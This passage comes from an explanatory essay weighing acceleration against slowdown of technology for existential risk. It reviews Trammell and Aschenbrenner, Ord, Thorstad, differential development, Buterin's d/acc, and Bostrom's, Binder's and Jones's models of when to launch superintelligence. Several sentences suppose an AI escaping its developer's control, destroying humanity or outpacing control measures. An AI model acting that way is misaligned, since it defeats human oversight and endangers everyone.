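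The hazard might rise faster than speed if people had less time to learn from one experiment before starting the next. It might rise more slowly if one safety measure covered many experiments. Testing sewage for new viruses, for example, costs about the same however many laboratories there are, but every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that once a society has started paying for safety, a brief acceleration lowers risk unless z exceeds 1 + β/(γ − 1), which equals 5 with the simulation's numbers. They warn that their formula exaggerates how far experiments can share safety measures, so the figure of 5 deserves little weight.

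The world faces state and transition risks together. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article on a business site, quotes a passage on this from the full December 2025 text. If faster experimentation raises the hazard more than proportionally, growth can be too fast for safety, but the safest rate is still above zero whenever existing technology carries some risk. That rate can be far below today's, so the result does not refute people who want to slow down, although the 2PM article treats it as a refutation.

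Ord's estimates show how far. Suppose the next range of technology takes a century to cross at today's speed, and that existing dangers add 0.002 to H while new steps add 0.18. If z is 2, crossing at s times today's speed gives

H = 0.002/s + 0.18s.

H is smallest when s is about 0.1, so the safest course would be to spend nearly a thousand years on the transition. This would reduce the chance of catastrophe from about 17% to about 4%. If z is 1, the same slowdown would leave the transition risk unchanged and raise the total risk to about 18%. On these figures, slowing down could reduce the risk by much more than it could increase it.

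The safest speed changes if existing technology is more dangerous. If we replace Ord's figures for nuclear war and climate change with the simulation's hazard of 0.1% a year, and keep z at 2, the safest speed would be about three quarters of today's. The argument therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the world already is and how much haste adds to the danger of each step. Nobody has measured z, and it probably differs between fields.

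### Protection that takes time

Even with state risk alone, speed can be harmful if protection improves with the calendar and not with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample to their own result. They let technology grow as (1 + t)^m, where t is time, while independent safety measures divide the hazard by (1 + t)². The cumulative hazard is then

H = ∫ (1 + t)^(m − 2) dt.

Over all future time, H is 1/(1 − m) if m is below 1, and infinite otherwise. If m is 0.5, H is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. Speeding technology up so that m is 1.5 reduces that chance to zero. If technology stood still, H would be 1 and the chance of survival about 37%, so a halt would be the safest of the three.

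Some protections seem to need time. Rival governments build trust over years of keeping agreements, and faster computers don't let them do this ten times as quickly. Other protections, such as vaccines, come from technology itself. Many need both. Diplomats had to negotiate the nuclear arms treaties of the 1970s, but they could do so partly because satellites let each side count the other's missiles.

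The wealth effect also depends on governments spending the right amount on safety. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that they will in *High risk, low reward* (2023). Safety from a global catastrophe benefits every country, so each would prefer to let the others pay for it, and politicians facing an election have little reason to protect people who will live centuries from now. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy could weaken or reverse their result, but they think it would have to be bad enough, for long enough, to outweigh the benefit of getting richer and more cautious sooner.

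Spending too little on safety would not by itself make slowing down helpful. Suppose the planner counts only 4% of a catastrophe's losses, as a country with 4% of the world's people might if it cared only about its own. A rough calculation with the draft's formulas suggests that the hazard would keep rising for about a century longer and that the chance of survival would drop from 65% to below 2%. But the planner would still become more careful only as technology made people richer, so a slowdown would prolong the danger.

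Slowing invention helps if new technologies arrive faster than regulators can make them safe. Suppose regulators can make ten technologies safe each year while inventors produce fifteen. The backlog grows by five a year, and slowing the inventors to ten would stop it growing. But if regulators needed five years to make each technology safe, however many they were handling, slowing invention would not help, because each one would still be dangerous for five years.

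### Whether the danger is temporary

The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", which a civilisation survives only if it learns to control its technology. Thorstad argues that people who think the current risk is very high need to believe something like this to justify expecting a long future. If the risk stayed at 20% a century, humanity would have about an 11% chance of surviving ten centuries and would last only about four more centuries on average.

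Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting safety unconvincing. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but he thinks they say too little about how this would happen or how it would reduce the risk so much. Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids, but Ord puts the total risk from natural causes at only 1 in 10,000 this century. A hostile AI or an engineered disease that killed everyone on Earth could probably also reach a colony on Mars.

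Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve one of the better arguments for expecting safety, but he was writing about a 2020 version by Aschenbrenner alone. In that version, consumption drives the hazard, and Thorstad objected that the most feared dangers, AI and engineered diseases, come mainly from technology. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 draft, the hazard rises directly with technology, which they think answers his objection.

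His point that safety research can itself be dangerous still applies. A system able to push an asteroid away from Earth might also be able to push one towards it. But Thorstad sets aside what may be the most important possibility, that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing the other risks.

If the danger never ends, humanity will eventually die out however fast it progresses, and faster progress can bring that end sooner. A world with a constant hazard of 0.1% a year lasts 1,000 years on average, while one with a hazard of 1% lasts 100. It would then make sense to stay at the safer level as long as possible. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration can reduce humanity's life expectancy in their model when γ is below 1.

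Ord (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *On the value of advancing progress*. Suppose humanity advances by a year, so that everything afterwards happens a year earlier. If humanity's end also comes a year earlier, people lose a year of life at today's standard and gain nothing in return. If the end comes on a fixed date, they gain an extra year at the much higher standard of the distant future. Ord thinks we know too little about which is true to be confident that general progress should go faster.

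Thorstad shows that nobody has established that the danger is temporary, but he doesn't show that it is permanent. Even a modest chance that it is temporary matters a great deal to people who care mainly about distant generations, because a very long future is likely only if the danger passes. For people who care mainly about the next few centuries, his doubts strengthen the case for delay if more dangerous technologies lie ahead.

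### Slowing everything or slowing one field

Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare faster and slower progress along a single path, with every field speeding up or slowing down together. The formula divides the hazard by the speed of progress, so a general slowdown raises H unless haste itself is dangerous or protection needs time. A targeted slowdown reduces both the overall speed of progress and the hazard at each level of technology. If the risk is purely state risk, a targeted slowdown makes the world safer whenever the hazard falls by a larger proportion than the speed.

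Suppose restrictions on one field cut the annual risk of catastrophe in the earlier example from 0.2% to 0.16% but slow technology as a whole by 10%. The period of risk would last 111 years instead of 100, but the total chance of catastrophe would fall from about 18% to about 16%. If the restrictions cut the annual risk only to 0.19%, the total chance would rise to about 19%.

Popular accounts often blur this difference. In *The Risks of Stagnation*, Aschenbrenner wrote that "it is stagnation that is risky", a claim about growth in general. *AI acceleration*, an article about the 2024 draft in the newsletter *Faster, please!*, acknowledges targeted regulation as an alternative but ends by warning that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all. The draft doesn't support that warning. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that their result is no argument against regulating risky technologies, since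 wealth lowers the hazard in their model largely by making people willing to accept severe regulation.

The more a restriction slows other progress, the more danger it must remove to be worthwhile. A ban on experiments that make a few viruses more contagious would barely affect technology as a whole, so even a small reduction in danger could justify it. Slowing AI would also slow the research that relies on it, including work on vaccines and other protections, so the slowdown would have to remove much more danger.

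## Changing the order of inventions instead of their speed

Steering changes which inventions arrive first, and aims to reduce danger without giving up much progress. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom wanted to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous. In nanotechnology, for example, he wanted defences in place before many countries could build the weapons, because a technology is very hard to contain once many people have it. He considered a development neutral for security if it helped attackers and defenders equally, but thought it could still be worthwhile, for instance as protection against natural hazards.

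Sandbrink, Hobbs, Swett and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into a principle for governments, research funders and companies. Sandberg, a co-author, builds on the paper in his chapter of the same name. Most work on responsible innovation had looked at one technology at a time. Sandbrink and colleagues proposed looking at many together, finding cases where one technology reduces the risk from another, and changing their relative timing. This requires anticipating what a technology will do and having some influence over when it arrives. They think both are sometimes possible, and that steering can help even after a harmful technology has spread widely. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), a revised version of the paper, renamed the approach.

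### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish three kinds of protective technology. One kind, safety technology, modifies the dangerous technology itself. In the 1960s, for example, the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that stop a weapon from working without a code. Sandberg notes that the armed forces resented the locks, took years to adopt them properly and may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. He thinks safety features often fail when engineers add them late, which is a reason to develop them early.

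A substitute technology provides the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of total shipments. After ten doublings, a panel costs about 11% of its original price, so early buyers made solar power affordable for later ones by buying panels when prices were high.

A defensive technology protects people from a dangerous one without interfering with its development. Sandberg's example is encryption that quantum computers can't break. A large quantum computer could decrypt most messages that people now encrypt, but cryptographers anticipated this and designed replacement encryption methods before anyone had built such a computer.

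At the start of December 2026, American security agencies and eight technology companies urged everyone to switch quickly to the new encryption (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #197*). The replacements already exist, but they protect only the people who have installed them.

### Why order matters if everything arrives anyway

Changing the order of inventions can reduce risk even if the technological completion conjecture is true and nobody can prevent any important invention forever. If a danger arrives before the protection against it, the world is exposed until the protection arrives. Sandberg points out that people could have invented vaccines before they began making long sea voyages. Both technologies would still have arrived, but people in the Americas might have escaped the epidemics that Europeans brought.

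Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 10 years and complete protection against it in 15. If the hazard is 2% a year during the five years between, the cumulative hazard is 0.1, which gives a 9.5% chance of catastrophe.

| Policy | Danger arrives | Protection arrives | Gap | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Year 10 | Year 15 | 5 years | 9.5% |
| Speed up the protection by five years | Year 10 | Year 10 | None | 0% |
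| Delay the danger by five years | Year 15 | Year 15 | None | 0% |
| Speed up the protection by two years and delay the danger by three | Year 13 | Year 13 | None | 0% |
| Delay both by five years | Year 15 | Year 20 | 5 years | 9.5% |
| Halve the speed of both | Year 20 | Year 30 | 10 years | 18% |

Three of these policies remove the risk, but they have different drawbacks. Delaying the danger by five years also delays anything good the technology can do. Speeding up the protection avoids this loss, but each extra year is probably harder to gain than the last, because good researchers are scarce and some experiments can't be rushed. If the burden of moving either date rises with the square of the number of years, moving one date by five years creates a burden of 25 units, while moving one by two years and the other by three creates a burden of 4 + 9 = 13. Combining the two will often be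 the least burdensome policy.

Partial success is also worthwhile. If a government could close only three years of the five-year gap, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 3.9%.

### When speeding everything up has lasting value

If both technologies arrived the same number of years earlier, the gap between them would not change. Ord argues in his essay on advancing progress that such a uniform advance has lasting value only if it doesn't also make humanity end sooner.

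Suppose the quality of life is 1 this year and rises by 1 each year, and humanity dies out after five years. The total is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. Now suppose progress jumps ahead by a year. If an asteroid kills everyone on the original date, the total becomes 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 20. If a weapon kills everyone, and people now invent it a year sooner, the total is 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14.

Ord thinks economists have mostly missed this because in their models progress continues forever, so there is always another good year to bring forward. He compares this to a Ponzi scheme in which the debt never comes due. He doubts that faster progress would lengthen the future much by protecting humanity from natural disasters sooner, since those disasters pose little risk of extinction and progress seems to have created larger risks.

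Steering avoids the problem because it can change how long humanity lasts. But Ord concludes that if advancing everything does harm and advancing some parts does good, advancing the remaining parts must do even more harm. Someone who accepts this might want to speed up moral and institutional progress while delaying technology and economic growth. Ord does not claim that general progress is bad, and he says his argument leaves open whether progress is better than standing still.

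### Knowing which technology protects

Inventors and officials have often misjudged what a technology would do. Hiram Maxim said his machine gun would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish research on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no military use for it. American engineers used the research to design a stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks it is easier to judge what a technology will do when the danger follows from one of its defining features, when it improves gradually, or when it spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects.

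Nielsen doubts that "protective" is a well-defined category. When he discusses examples with well-informed people, some call a technology obviously defensive and others obviously offensive. Devices that connect brains to computers might help people keep up with AI, but they might also let a company or government influence what people think.

Another of his examples is the shield against long-range missiles that President Reagan proposed in the 1980s. Suppose a shield stops 90% of the missiles fired at a country. If a rival launches 1,000, 100 get through. But if the country with the shield attacks first and destroys all but 50 of the rival's missiles, only five get through when the rival retaliates. The shield works best for a country that starts the war, so it could make both sides more likely to strike early. Against a single missile launched by accident, the same shield would be purely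 defensive.

Vaccines are an easier case. Nielsen thinks they are clearly protective on balance, even though a government could vaccinate its own people before releasing a disease, or deny a vaccine to an enemy. Sharing vaccines widely would remove most of the opportunity for misuse.

Some people see geoengineering as protection against climate change, but the climate scientist Alan Robock warns that it could disrupt the Indian monsoon and so the food supply of a large part of humanity. Bostrom has advised against developing forms that would let individuals drastically change the climate on their own. Methods that only a large government could carry out would be less dangerous in this respect, so funders could favor them without deciding whether geoengineering as a whole is protective.

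Superintelligence is the hardest case. In 2002 Bostrom listed it among the technologies most worth promoting. He argued that people would have to face its dangers eventually anyway, and that it could help them develop defences against nanotechnology much sooner. Nielsen replies that superintelligence would make things worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He suspects that few people today would call work on it protective, and he wonders how far such opinions follow whatever people worry about most, which was nanotechnology in 2002 and is AI now. Yet he has come to think it at least plausible that people will need superintelligence to develop other protections.

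Superintelligence can therefore protect against one danger and create another. People who disagree about how soon it should arrive can still agree that reliable ways of controlling it should arrive first.

Sandbrink and colleagues avoid some of Nielsen's difficulty by considering one risk at a time. A funder can ask whether better air filters would reduce the spread of a virus without deciding whether air filters are good for the world. This approach doesn't resolve the case of the missile shield, because the shield's effect on the risk of nuclear war depends on how a rival responds. So Nielsen's doubts are strongest for technologies that work by changing other people's behaviour, and for those with very many uses. They hardly apply to flame-resistant building materials, which he calls a clear case.

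Steering can work without perfect foresight. Suppose a funder can bring one technology forward by two years. The five-year gap shrinks to three years if the technology is protective, but grows to seven if it turns out to be a danger. A funder who is right 70% of the time reduces the gap to 4.2 years on average, less than half the improvement from perfect judgement. At 50%, the average gap stays at five years. Nielsen recommends regularly getting judgements from several independent people.

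### Steering compared with pausing

Developing a protection usually requires much less agreement than pausing a danger. Suppose 20 governments and foundations could each pay for a protective project, and each has a 10% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one pays is 88%. If a pause needs all 20 to take part, and each has a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that they all agree is only 12%. In reality their decisions would influence one another, but the difference would remain large. Sandberg describes this as the unilateralist's curse turning into a blessing, since one funder with good judgement is enough even if the rest are mistaken.

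Steering also keeps more of the benefits of technology and meets less resistance. Researchers usually fight cuts to their field but welcome new money for another. However, speeding up safety work helps little where manufacturers already improve safety quickly, as they do when their own customers bear an obvious danger. After several crashes of the first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, other companies soon learned to build much safer planes. Nielsen thinks markets do far worse when the harm falls on strangers, takes a long time to appear or is difficult to measure. Governments and charities can add the most in those cases.

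Neglect can greatly delay a protective technology, as it did with mRNA vaccines. Disappointing results with related technologies, including DNA vaccines, had given the approach a poor reputation. Speeding up its development would not have required a treaty, and according to IFP, an American think tank, the vaccines could have been available before a global emergency and would have saved many lives.

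A pause requires less foresight than changing the order of inventions. A government has to believe that a field is dangerous, but it doesn't have to know what form the danger will take or which invention would prevent it. This is a considerable advantage when the main fear is a danger nobody has thought of yet.

But a pause can also delay the protection, particularly if it comes from the same research as the danger. As the table shows, if both are delayed by five years, the period of risk starts five years later but lasts just as long. A pause might still help if people use the extra time well or if it exempts protective work, but whoever writes the exemption must again predict which work will be protective.

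*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) makes a stronger argument against slowing everything. It models a world in which small groups obtain new capabilities T years after large organisations do. Large organisations use the latest science for defence, while the attackers are small groups using older science. If science grows at a rate g, the ratio of defensive to offensive capabilities is

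(s/o)(1 + g)^T,

where s and o measure how readily science produces each kind. The ratio rises with g, so slower science lets attackers catch up. With a 20-year lag, cutting growth from 2% to 1% a year lowers (1 + g)^T from 1.49 to 1.22. If AI gave small groups immediate access to half of the capabilities they lack, the fall would be from about 1.20 to 1.10. Defenders would have a smaller advantage, but slowing down would still reduce it.

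This result holds for attackers such as a terrorist group with old equipment, but not for an accident in the most advanced laboratory or an AI system that its developer can't control. It also concerns a slowdown of all science, so it isn't a reason to oppose delaying one dangerous line of research that contributes little to defence.

### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has popularised steering technology among people who dislike both bans and unrestrained growth. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that profit-seeking will not automatically lead to the right direction. He calls his philosophy d/acc, for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It covers defence against physical attack, disease, hacking and misinformation.

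Buterin's main addition to Bostrom's idea is that protection shouldn't depend on trusting whoever is in charge. In *d/acc* (2025), he cites Bostrom's "freedom tags" as an example of the centralised control that worries him, and argues that central authorities are often the source of the danger. He writes that governments funded risky virus research that may have caused the covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that covid spreads through the air. He also thinks free societies do best when defence is easy, because people who can't protect themselves turn to a strong ruler.

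Decentralisation has its own danger, since attackers can also use a tool that is available to everyone. Buterin accepts this and criticises people who want to decentralise AI without asking whether it will favour attack or defence. He prefers tools that are better for protecting than for destroying. His approach is therefore harder to apply to general-purpose AI than to, say, air filters.

He had opposed slowing technology in general, partly because the benefits would be lost and partly because whoever cheats most would get ahead. But he found one criticism compelling, which was that people could build all these defences if they had half a century to prepare, but would also have to "slow down the bad" if AI of roughly human ability were three years away and superintelligence three years after that.

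Buterin responded with the regulation he would support if the risk were high and the time short. He would begin with legal liability for harm, possibly extending it to the owners of equipment that an AI takes over, which would encourage them to secure their equipment. If that were not enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year of emergency effort could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work.

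Buterin is the best-known advocate of accelerating defensive technology, but by November 2026 Francis (2026) was reporting in *Crypto Bubble Check* that he had also come to back slowing the race to build AI data centres. In December, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*, he argued against relying on one supposedly safe company to gain a decisive lead. He favoured international oversight and defences spread among many people.

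### When steering cannot work without slowing

Speeding up protection is not enough if the danger will arrive before even the fastest effort could produce it. Suppose a danger is three years away and its protection needs at least eight more years, however much anyone spends. The protection will arrive at least five years too late unless someone delays the danger.

AI could create such a gap by speeding up research unevenly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that automated research may advance capabilities faster than safety, because safety is harder to measure. Governments and other institutions may not get faster at all. Rushed officials might also adopt restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce, so a moderate slowdown could lead to better regulation later.

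*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds a useful qualification. If important new capabilities reach the public every six months but safeguards take a year to prepare, the danger isn't necessarily growing. Existing safeguards may already cover the new capabilities, or a developer may delay the release. What widens the gap is capability growing faster than control:

dC_AI/dt > dC_control/dt.

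Steering can work by speeding up protection alone if more money and talent can raise the right-hand side enough. Otherwise, the left-hand side has to fall.

Some protections are invented in time but spread too slowly. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes how attackers can study a published software patch, work out the flaw it fixes and attack organisations that haven't installed it. AI makes this easier. It can also help defenders, but old software and slow procedures limit how much weaker organisations gain. Better patches won't help these organisations much unless the patches are also easier to install or the organisations have more time to install them.

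Relying on defence also becomes riskier as the number of dangers grows. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about this approach in a world where governments barely regulate AI, because the defences would have to work against every kind of weapon of mass destruction. If there were ten kinds, and the chance of an adequate defence against each were an independent 90%, the chance of being safe from all ten would be only about 35%. Delaying the few weapons that are hardest to defend against might then do more good than improving defences against the others.

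Protective research can also speed up the danger. Nielsen thinks some work on making AI safe has plausibly brought superintelligence closer. If such research made the protection arrive two years earlier but the danger three years earlier, the gap between the danger's arrival and the protection's would grow by a year. Funders would then have to choose different research or combine this research with limits on how developers could use the results.

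There may be no possible defence against some technologies, in which case a temporary delay would only postpone the danger. A lasting ban might prevent it, and a good substitute could make the ban easier to maintain by reducing demand for the dangerous technology.

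## Weighing the cost of delay against the risk it removes

People argue most about the harm of delay in the case of superintelligence, which might kill everyone but might also cure fatal diseases. About 170,000 people die every day, so delaying it by a year could result in up to 62 million deaths that it would have prevented.

How much risk a delay must remove to justify its cost depends on whose interests count. A person-affecting view counts only people who exist now, while an impersonal view also counts everyone who might live in the future.

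### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom made the best-known impersonal calculation in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has roughly 10^13 stars. If people could settle it and each star supported 10 billion people, 10^23 people could live there at once. Each century of delay would then mean about that many fewer lives, or more than ten trillion fewer a second. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be around 10^38 lives a century.

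Bostrom concludes that safety matters more than speed for someone who wants as much well-being as possible, because extinction would lose the whole future and a delay loses only a small part of it. He writes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts a billion years and every year of it is equally valuable, a one-point increase in the chance of survival is worth 1% of that time, or ten million years.

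He isn't recommending such a wait. On this view, lost time hardly matters, and nearly all the harm from a delay comes from the chance that something else destroys humanity first.

The figure depends on valuing distant years as much as near ones. If a delay would raise humanity's chance of survival from 90% to 91%, someone who discounts the future by 3% a year should accept a delay of at most ln(91/90)/0.03 years, or about four months. The figure also depends on the future being very long. In Thorstad's example, where humanity lasts only about four more centuries on average, a gain of one percentage point would justify a delay of about four years.

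*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* raises a different objection, which is that if AI destroyed humanity, it would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive today but not necessarily an astronomical loss. An asteroid could leave the universe without intelligent life, but an AI that destroyed humanity could build its own civilisation and settle the stars.

This objection works only if the AI civilisation would be almost exactly as valuable as ours. If it were 99% as valuable, reducing the risk of AI takeover by one percentage point would still be worth 1% of ten million years of delay, or 100,000 years. Some people think that AI systems would have no experiences, in which case their civilisation might have no value at all. The essay dismisses this as a confusion about consciousness, but even a 1% chance that their civilisation would have no value would make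 the same reduction in risk worth 100,000 years of delay.

The essay's doubts about prediction are harder to answer. Nobody would accept a devastating war for its supposed benefits over the next billion years, and a delay might only postpone a world run by AI without improving it. Extinction is unusual, though, because it is permanent. The difficult prediction is whether a delay would make it less likely, which concerns the next few decades.

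According to the essay, if we leave aside the distant future, a one-year delay is worth it to lower the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but a ten-year delay is not worth it to lower the risk by one. A simple count of lives supports both judgments. In a population of eight billion, lowering the risk by ten percentage points prevents 800 million expected deaths, while 62 million people die during a year of delay. Lowering it by one point prevents 80 million, while 620 million die during a decade of delay. By this count, a delay must remove about 0.8 percentage points of risk per year to prevent as many deaths as occur during it.

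### The go/no-go test for people alive today

*Astronomical Waste* already gave different advice to people with a person-affecting view, which was to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk that people alive today will die of old age before new technology can save them. Bostrom quantifies this tradeoff in his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence.

His simplest model is a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He takes the average person to have 40 years left. After a successful launch, he assumes, medicine would give everyone the mortality of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

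(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when x is below about 97%.

This limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. It depends too on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as one now. Bostrom discounts future years in some of his other models, by 3% a year in the middle case. With that rate, the limit in the go/no-go test is

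1 − (0.0007 + 0.03)/(0.025 + 0.03),

or about 44%.

The test leaves out future generations and the possibility that superintelligence could make life worse than death. If such an outcome were as bad as 1,400 healthy years are good, a 1% chance of it would count as much as a 2% chance of extinction. Bostrom also sets aside subjects he calls "arcane", such as aliens and the moral status of digital minds.

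Most importantly, the test leaves out the option of waiting. Few people in the debate want to give up superintelligence forever, so the 97% limit is little help in deciding whether a ten-year delay would be worthwhile.

Bostrom warns that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", partly because real attempts at a pause could backfire. In a preface to the online version, he advises readers against "fixating too much on all the specific numbers". He tentatively suggests developing the system quickly and then slowing down before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"), because he expects safety work to go fastest once the system exists.

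### When to stop waiting

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, by Binder (2021), gives a rule for choosing the date. Let P be the probability that a launch would be fatal. Safety research shrinks P at a rate s, and while the world waits, something else might kill people at a yearly rate m. To keep the example simple, ignore the value of life before the launch and consider only the chance of reaching a successful one. If the launch happens after t years, that chance is

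exp(−mt) × (1 − P).

Waiting a little longer reduces the launch risk at a rate of sP a year. It also costs m(1 − P) a year, which is the chance of dying during the wait multiplied by the chance that the launch would have succeeded. (People who die while waiting lose nothing in this calculation if the launch would have killed them anyway.) Waiting pays as long as sP is greater than m(1 − P), so the best time to launch is when

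P = m/(m + s).

If the risk starts at P₀, reaching that point takes ln(P₀/P)/s years.

On a person-affecting view, m covers death from any cause, so forty years of remaining life corresponds to an m of 2.5% a year. On an impersonal view, m covers only existential catastrophes, because humanity continues when individuals die. The table assumes 0.1% a year for these catastrophes and a starting launch risk of 50%.

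| Rate at which launch risk shrinks (s) | Ordinary mortality (m = 2.5%) | Existential risk only (m = 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | Launch at once, at 50% risk | Wait 118 years, to 4.8% |
| 5% a year | Wait 8 years, to 33% | Wait 65 years, to 2% |
| 20% a year | Wait 7.5 years, to 11% | Wait 23 years, to 0.5% |
| 50% a year | Wait 4.7 years, to 4.8% | Wait 11 years, to 0.2% |

People who would accept a 97% risk if the choice were now or never should refuse any risk above 11% if it is shrinking by 20% a year, because waiting would improve their odds.

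The impersonal view also looks less extreme here. Someone who would accept a ten-million-year delay to reduce risk by one percentage point should launch after 23 years, because from then on waiting adds more risk than it removes. Even with Ord's much lower figures for nuclear war and climate change, about 0.002% a year in total, the wait is only 43 years. The rate of safety progress, s, makes a bigger difference. Lowering it from 20% to 2% lengthens the impersonal wait from 23 years to 118, but eliminates the person-affecting wait.

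Bostrom finds a similar pattern in his more detailed models, where the longest delays come at intermediate rates of safety progress. Fast progress soon makes the risk low enough to launch, while very slow progress removes too little risk to justify waiting. He also counts the value of life before the launch, which changes the risk at which it is best to launch to (m − m₁)/(m + s), where m₁ is the mortality rate after success. This adds about two months to the delay in the 7.5-year example. Most of his recommended delays are under ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow.

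However, the 2.5% figure exaggerates the harm of a short delay. It would mean about 200 million deaths a year. The real number is less than a third of that, because most people alive today are far from old age. With the real death rate of about 0.8% a year, the wait in the same example would be about 13 years and the launch risk just under 4%. The best wait would be somewhat shorter, since the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

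The best date also differs greatly from person to person. An 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying each year should accept a 20% launch risk after 4.6 years. A healthy 20-year-old already has the mortality that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so an early launch would not improve their chance of surviving the next few years. Sick and very poor people have less to lose and more to gain, so Bostrom notes that giving extra weight to people who are badly off would favour an earlier date.

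Bostrom rejects the view, held by some people, that a life of about 70 years is complete and that further years add little. If that view were right, the young would lose much more from a failed launch than the old would gain from a successful one, and the best launch date would be later. He thinks people who hold it may be judging old age as it is now, with its illness and loneliness, rather than a longer life in good health. Even now, many old people want more time. In one study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most a month of their remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

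Better medicine could make waiting for superintelligence much less deadly. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. A 50-year wait might then carry no more risk of death than a wait of less than ten years does today. Some readers of his paper complained that he treated this as a side case when it might save lives without the risks of superintelligence. He agreed that progress against ageing would be a good way to justify a longer wait, but pointed out that it had been slow so far.

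In Binder's model, rivalry can also lead to an early launch. Suppose a government thinks that a rival has a 1% chance of destroying it each year. With s at 20%, the government should launch once the risk falls to 4.8%, while humanity as a whole should wait until it falls to 0.5%. Binder worries that publishing a safety technique could therefore increase the danger by making a launch look acceptable to a frightened government too soon. But in the model, that government would eventually have launched at 4.8% anyway, so publishing would do harm only if something useful, such as an agreement with the rival, would have happened in the meantime.

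### How much extra wealth is worth

Superintelligence might also make people very rich. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal article 2024), Charles Jones asks how much existential risk that wealth would justify. The answer depends mainly on γ, which again measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

In Jones's first model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to use it. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as this ratio is below 10, the growth rate divided by the risk.

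As people get richer, the ratio rises from 6 towards the limit of 10, at which society should stop using the AI. If γ is 1, so that each doubling of consumption is equally valuable, the ratio rises so slowly that consumption has to increase 55-fold to reach the limit. That takes 40 years, with a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time. If γ is 2, society should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the limit falls from 10 to 5. The ratio is already above that, so society should not use the AI at all, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3.

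Jones chose the 1% and 2% figures only as illustrations. In his second model, he avoids them by calculating the largest one-time risk that society should accept. In that model, the economy would grow by 2% a year without AI, and people would have a 1% chance of dying each year.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
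| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 2 or more, a year of life can only get so good, and Americans are already fairly close to that limit. Even infinite consumption is then worth only a small risk. The model sets no such limit on the value of living longer, so halving mortality raises the acceptable risk much more than infinite consumption does. Most of this increase has little to do with wealth, since at the 1% discount rate Jones uses, halving mortality would justify a 25% risk even if consumption never grew faster.

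Jones's low limits therefore apply only to an AI that makes people rich without helping them live longer. A commenter in *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, noticed that the smallest limit, about 2%, requires AI to have no effect on mortality. This seems unlikely for a technology powerful enough to make the economy grow five times as fast.

Growiec and Prettner (2026) find in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a planner with realistic aversion to risk may prefer not to develop AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people, if the danger of extinction can't be eliminated. That changes only if there is no limit to how good life can become. Even then, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the danger, so Growiec and Prettner think the world spends far too little on AI safety.

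In Jones's model, caring more about the future can make people accept either less or more risk from AI, depending on whether AI reduces mortality. If it doesn't, a lower discount rate makes people more cautious, as in *Astronomical Waste*, because they have more to lose. If AI halves mortality, a low enough discount rate makes them accept a risk of more than 90%. This happens because the model, like Bostrom's go/no-go test, offers only one chance, so people who refuse the AI keep today's mortality forever. If they could wait and get the same longer lives later at a lower risk, caring about the future would again be a reason for patience. Jones acknowledges that his model leaves out the option of waiting until safety work has reduced the risk, which may be best.

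### What people want besides a longer life

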